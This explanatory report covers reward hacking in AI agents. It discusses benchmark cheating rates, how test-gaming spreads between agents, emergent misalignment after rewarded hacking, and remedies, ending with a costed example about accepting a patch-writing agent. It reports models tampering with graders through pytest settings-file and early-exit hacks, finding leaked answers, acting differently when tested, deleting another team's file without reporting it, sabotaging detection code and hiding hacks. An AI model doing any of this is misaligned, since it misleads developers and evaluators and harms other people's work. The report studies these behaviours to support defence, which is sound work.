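A low rate of gaming in one environment may not hold in another, and a model that can identify a test can also behave better during it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark in about 80 percent of its attempts. In another test, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found and decoded the answers online.

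Developers have the same problem with their own results. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its Sol model, but OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations show. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July 2026 incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks.

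If an agent that passed earlier tests games its performance measure in a new environment, those tests were too narrow. If it doesn't, we should be more confident that it won't game the measure elsewhere, but mainly in environments like those tested. Private tests by an outside organization are more persuasive than public ones because developers can't train on them.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes such results for 20 models. Its gaming score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that testers ran each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario,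 an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

This definition is broader than what a measure designer would call gaming. Deleting the file is closer to carelessness with other people's property, and a model could do badly on such scenarios without ever tampering with a grader.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating (%) |
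|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Multiplying 25 scenarios by five gives 125 runs, but no whole number of runs out of 125 makes 62.8 percent, so some scenarios must have had more than one variant. The published interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If that is a 95 percent interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give:

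0.041 × 0.959 / (0.033 / 1.96)² ≈ 139

GPT-6.2 Astra and the other model differ by 3.3 points. If both scores are equally precise, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8, so chance could explain it, but chance can't explain the gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of whom presumably appear in its rankings. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. The results for each model and each environment are free to download, so other researchers can at least check whether a ranking depends on a few scenarios.

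### Gaming that spreads between agents

Nearly all these tests examine one agent at a time. Wijk and colleagues described how agents in the July 2026 incident taught one another to get around a grader. An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently after seeing what other agents do without being penalized.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80 percent of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Nearly all the tasks were impossible tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, and the instructions explicitly prohibited treating test inputs specially. An agent could instead write ABORT and explain the problem.

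When working alone, 4 of 60 agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submitted code, with code that passed the visible tests labeled "accepted". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

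Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of exposure. The cheats came from live teammates, so the agents that saw one were more likely to be working on problems where cheating was easy. A later experiment removed that difference by planting the cheats in the record. These are the percentages of agents that cheated, with 78 agents in each cell:

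| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Seeing a single accepted cheat was enough to make most agents cheat. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one, though its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.5 percent.

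Rejecting a cheat only weakly deterred other agents from cheating. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, almost all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

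Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The record also contains working code for a test that no honest program can pass, and a rejection doesn't remove that code. The experiments support both explanations, since the acceptance label changed how many agents copied and most still copied without it. A measurement of the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, is less helpful. With the label, that state looked somewhat more like that of a model with permission to cheat, but the two confidence intervals overlap.

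The habit of cheating only partly carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

Warnings work better before the record shows a cheat as accepted. When an honest teammate sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20 percent if the record hadn't labeled the cheat and 82 percent if the record already showed it as accepted. With an unlabeled cheat and 80 agents per condition, 61 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

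Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds, but only to 12 percent when the honest agents posted warnings. On the other problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The evidence that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from a single problem, and Vaid doesn't explain why no agents cheated on the other.

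Hu and colleagues studied the same danger, but started with an agent that had learned to game pytest during training. Agents that had not learned this received 3, 5 or 10 examples of its code from other tasks and then wrote their own programs. The table gives the percentage of those programs that were confirmed hacks.

| Agent receiving the code | Settings-file hack, 3 examples | Settings-file hack, 10 examples | Early-exit hack, 10 examples |
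|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The settings file spread more easily, probably because it looks like part of an ordinary test setup that a programmer might reuse. Vaid similarly found that agents copied other agents' cheats in 48 of 84 cases but copied the experimenters' cheats in only 11 of 84.

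The two studies seem to disagree about which company's models are most resistant, but they didn't test any of the same receiving models. A low rate can also mean that a model didn't understand the trick, which may be true of Llama-3.3-70B but is unlikely for GPT-5.5.

The studies agree more about when gaming lasts. In Hu and colleagues' chains, where each agent learned from the one before, honest solutions generally made hacks a smaller share of the solutions over the full set of tasks. On tasks that the agents solved honestly at most half the time, hacks often persisted after the agent that introduced them had left. In some chains, the code comments explaining why the hack was needed became more persuasive. Vaid's tasks had no honest solution, which helps explain the very high rates.

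Both studies suggest checking work before other agents can see it. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading. Hu and colleagues found that code review, by the coder or by a separate agent, reduced the number of hacks delivered, though the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

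### What rewarded gaming teaches beyond the task

If training has rewarded gaming, the damage may extend beyond the exercises where it happened. Anthropic's MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about the three pytest tricks, either in the prompt or through additional training on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it in coding environments where those tricks worked, taken from Anthropic's training runs.

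The model learned to use them, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and when asked about its goals, it often reasoned about hiding its real ones. In a test where it worked on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

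One possible explanation is that the model learned what kind of agent it is, as well as the trick itself. A model repeatedly rewarded for doing what it has learned its developers don't want may come to act like an agent that does such things in general. The result of the experiment with changed instructions, described below, fits this explanation.

One objection is that the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where they would work, whereas in an ordinary training run the model has to discover the tricks itself. Hu and colleagues' results give this objection some support, since models that went through the same reinforcement learning without the invented documents passed almost no hacks on to other agents. But descriptions of these tricks are now easy to find online, so future models may need no special documents.

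Later work supports the general finding. Anthropic's 2026 experiment with 80 flawed training environments, described in the previous section, also produced models that attacked outside systems in simulations. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which cheating learned during training led to more serious misbehavior. However, all of this evidence comes from one company. Hu and colleagues reproduced the first step, the learned gaming, on four open models from other developers, but they studied how hacks spread, not whether the models became malicious.

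Developers therefore shouldn't judge a gaming incident only by the harm it did. Hard-coding the answer to a practice exercise harms nobody, but if training rewarded an agent for it many times, testers should also check the agent for deception and sabotage on unrelated work.

### Repairing, penalizing or relabeling

The direct way to correct gaming is to fix the environment and retrain the agent. Once the loophole is closed, the trick earns no reward, so training no longer reinforces it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the model from learning to game also prevented the wider misconduct.

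Restarting from a version saved before the gaming began is safer than continuing with the current agent. In a repaired environment, an agent that has stopped trying a trick gets no further feedback about it, so the tendency could remain and reappear elsewhere. Restarting takes more computation, and it works only if testers can tell when the gaming started. Repairs cover only the flaws that people have found, so testers should check the new agent on loopholes of a different kind from the one they closed.

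Penalties are useful when a flaw is hard to remove. Suppose a pass earns one point, an honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time, and a cheat always passes unless a monitor catches it, which happens 60 percent of the time. If a caught cheat scores zero, cheating averages 0.4 points and honest work averages 0.3. If a caught cheat loses a point, cheating averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so honest work scores higher.

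The monitor's false alarms then become harmful. If 20 of 1,000 attempts involve gaming, and the monitor catches 12 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts, training will penalize 49 honest attempts along with the 12 cheats. Unusual but legitimate solutions are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. Penalties based on a monitor can also teach an agent to hide its gaming instead of stopping.

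The third method, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions but not the flaw or the reward. During training, developers state in the prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to exploit them, but it no longer learns this as an act of disobedience. Developers remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, telling the model in the training prompt that gaming was acceptable reduced its wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, even though it gamed more than 99 percent of the training tasks. The trick and the reward were the same as before, which is good evidence that what the model learned depended partly on how the prompt described the act.

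Hu and colleagues' experiment included the opposite instruction. They described the three tricks to their models under five prompts, ranging from a request to use them to a prohibition, and trained with the same leaky reward each time. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the gaming but didn't prevent it. Models given those prompts often hid the hack or wrote that it was there to prevent hacking. When asked separately, one of the models could still identify the tricks as hacks. Giving a model a rule that its reward contradicts seems to be a poor way to teach it to obey.

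Inoculation has limits that matter in security. A model that gamed nearly every task in training has had little training in solving tasks honestly, and it can still game them. It might also do so whenever an instruction in deployment resembles the one from training. Vaid's sentence about how acceptance works increased cheating even though it wasn't meant as permission.

For a patch-writing agent, repair should come first because, unlike penalties and inoculation, it also teaches the agent to write better patches. Penalties make sense for violations that a program can detect with near certainty, such as an edited test file. Inoculation is best kept for flaws that developers suspect but can't find or fix in time, as protection against the wider effects.

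### Deciding whether to accept a patch-writing agent

Suppose a software company has trained an agent to patch vulnerabilities in its own products. The figures here are invented. During training, the agent earned a reward if its patch blocked the PoC and passed the regression tests. The company then tests the agent on 100 withheld bugs, and 88 of its patches meet both conditions. Only 61 of those also pass the developers' tests and block a set of new attacks, so the other 27 only appear finished.

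The testers next give the agent 100 impossible tasks, in which blocking the PoC breaks a feature that another test requires. The agent passes six, all by detecting that a test is running. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of such passes could be from about 3 to 12 percent.

For the transcript review, they use 200 runs, two for each withheld bug. A monitor flags 20, and people confirm gaming in eight. They also read a random 60 of the 180 unflagged transcripts and find one more case. Their estimate for all 200 runs is

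8 + 180 × (1/60) = 11

or 5.5 percent. Most of the 27 flawed patches must therefore be honest failures. In 50 runs on products written in another programming language, gaming appears in seven, or 14 percent, so the first environment made the agent look better than it is.

Whether to use the agent depends on what errors cost. A sound patch saves the company six hours of an engineer's time, and a flawed one that reaches customers costs 40. If the company released every patch that satisfies the training measure, 100 bugs would bring

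61 × 6 − 27 × 40 = −714 hours

Automatic release would be worthwhile only if fewer than about 13 percent of the released patches were flawed, but 31 percent are.

Human review takes 1.5 hours per patch, or 132 hours for all 88. The company mixes 50 patches it knows are bad, including some that game the tests, into the reviewers' ordinary work, and the reviewers catch 40, or 80 percent. At that rate, 5.4 flawed patches per 100 bugs would get through, and the balance would be 366 − 132 − 216 = +18 hours. But the agent is worth using only if the reviewers catch at least 78 percent, and 50 patches are too few to distinguish a catch rate of 80 percent from one of 70, so the company turns this version down.

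The developers add more attacks and feature tests to the training measure, hide the signs that a test is running, and retrain from a version saved before the gaming began. They then repeat every test with new bugs and new impossible tasks.

| Test (invented figures) | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the PoC and passes the regression tests | 88 of 100 | 79 of 100 |
| Also passes the developers' tests and new attacks | 61 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
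| Passes an impossible task | 6 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Estimated gaming in transcripts | 11 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Gaming in the other programming language | 7 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The increase from 61 to 66 sound patches could be due to chance, but the fall from 27 to 13 flawed ones probably isn't. Releasing patches automatically would still lose 124 hours per 100 bugs. With the same reviewers, the retrained agent saves about 174 hours, and it would save time even if the reviewers caught only half of the flawed patches. The company accepts the agent provided an engineer reviews every patch, although its score on the original measure has dropped by nine points.
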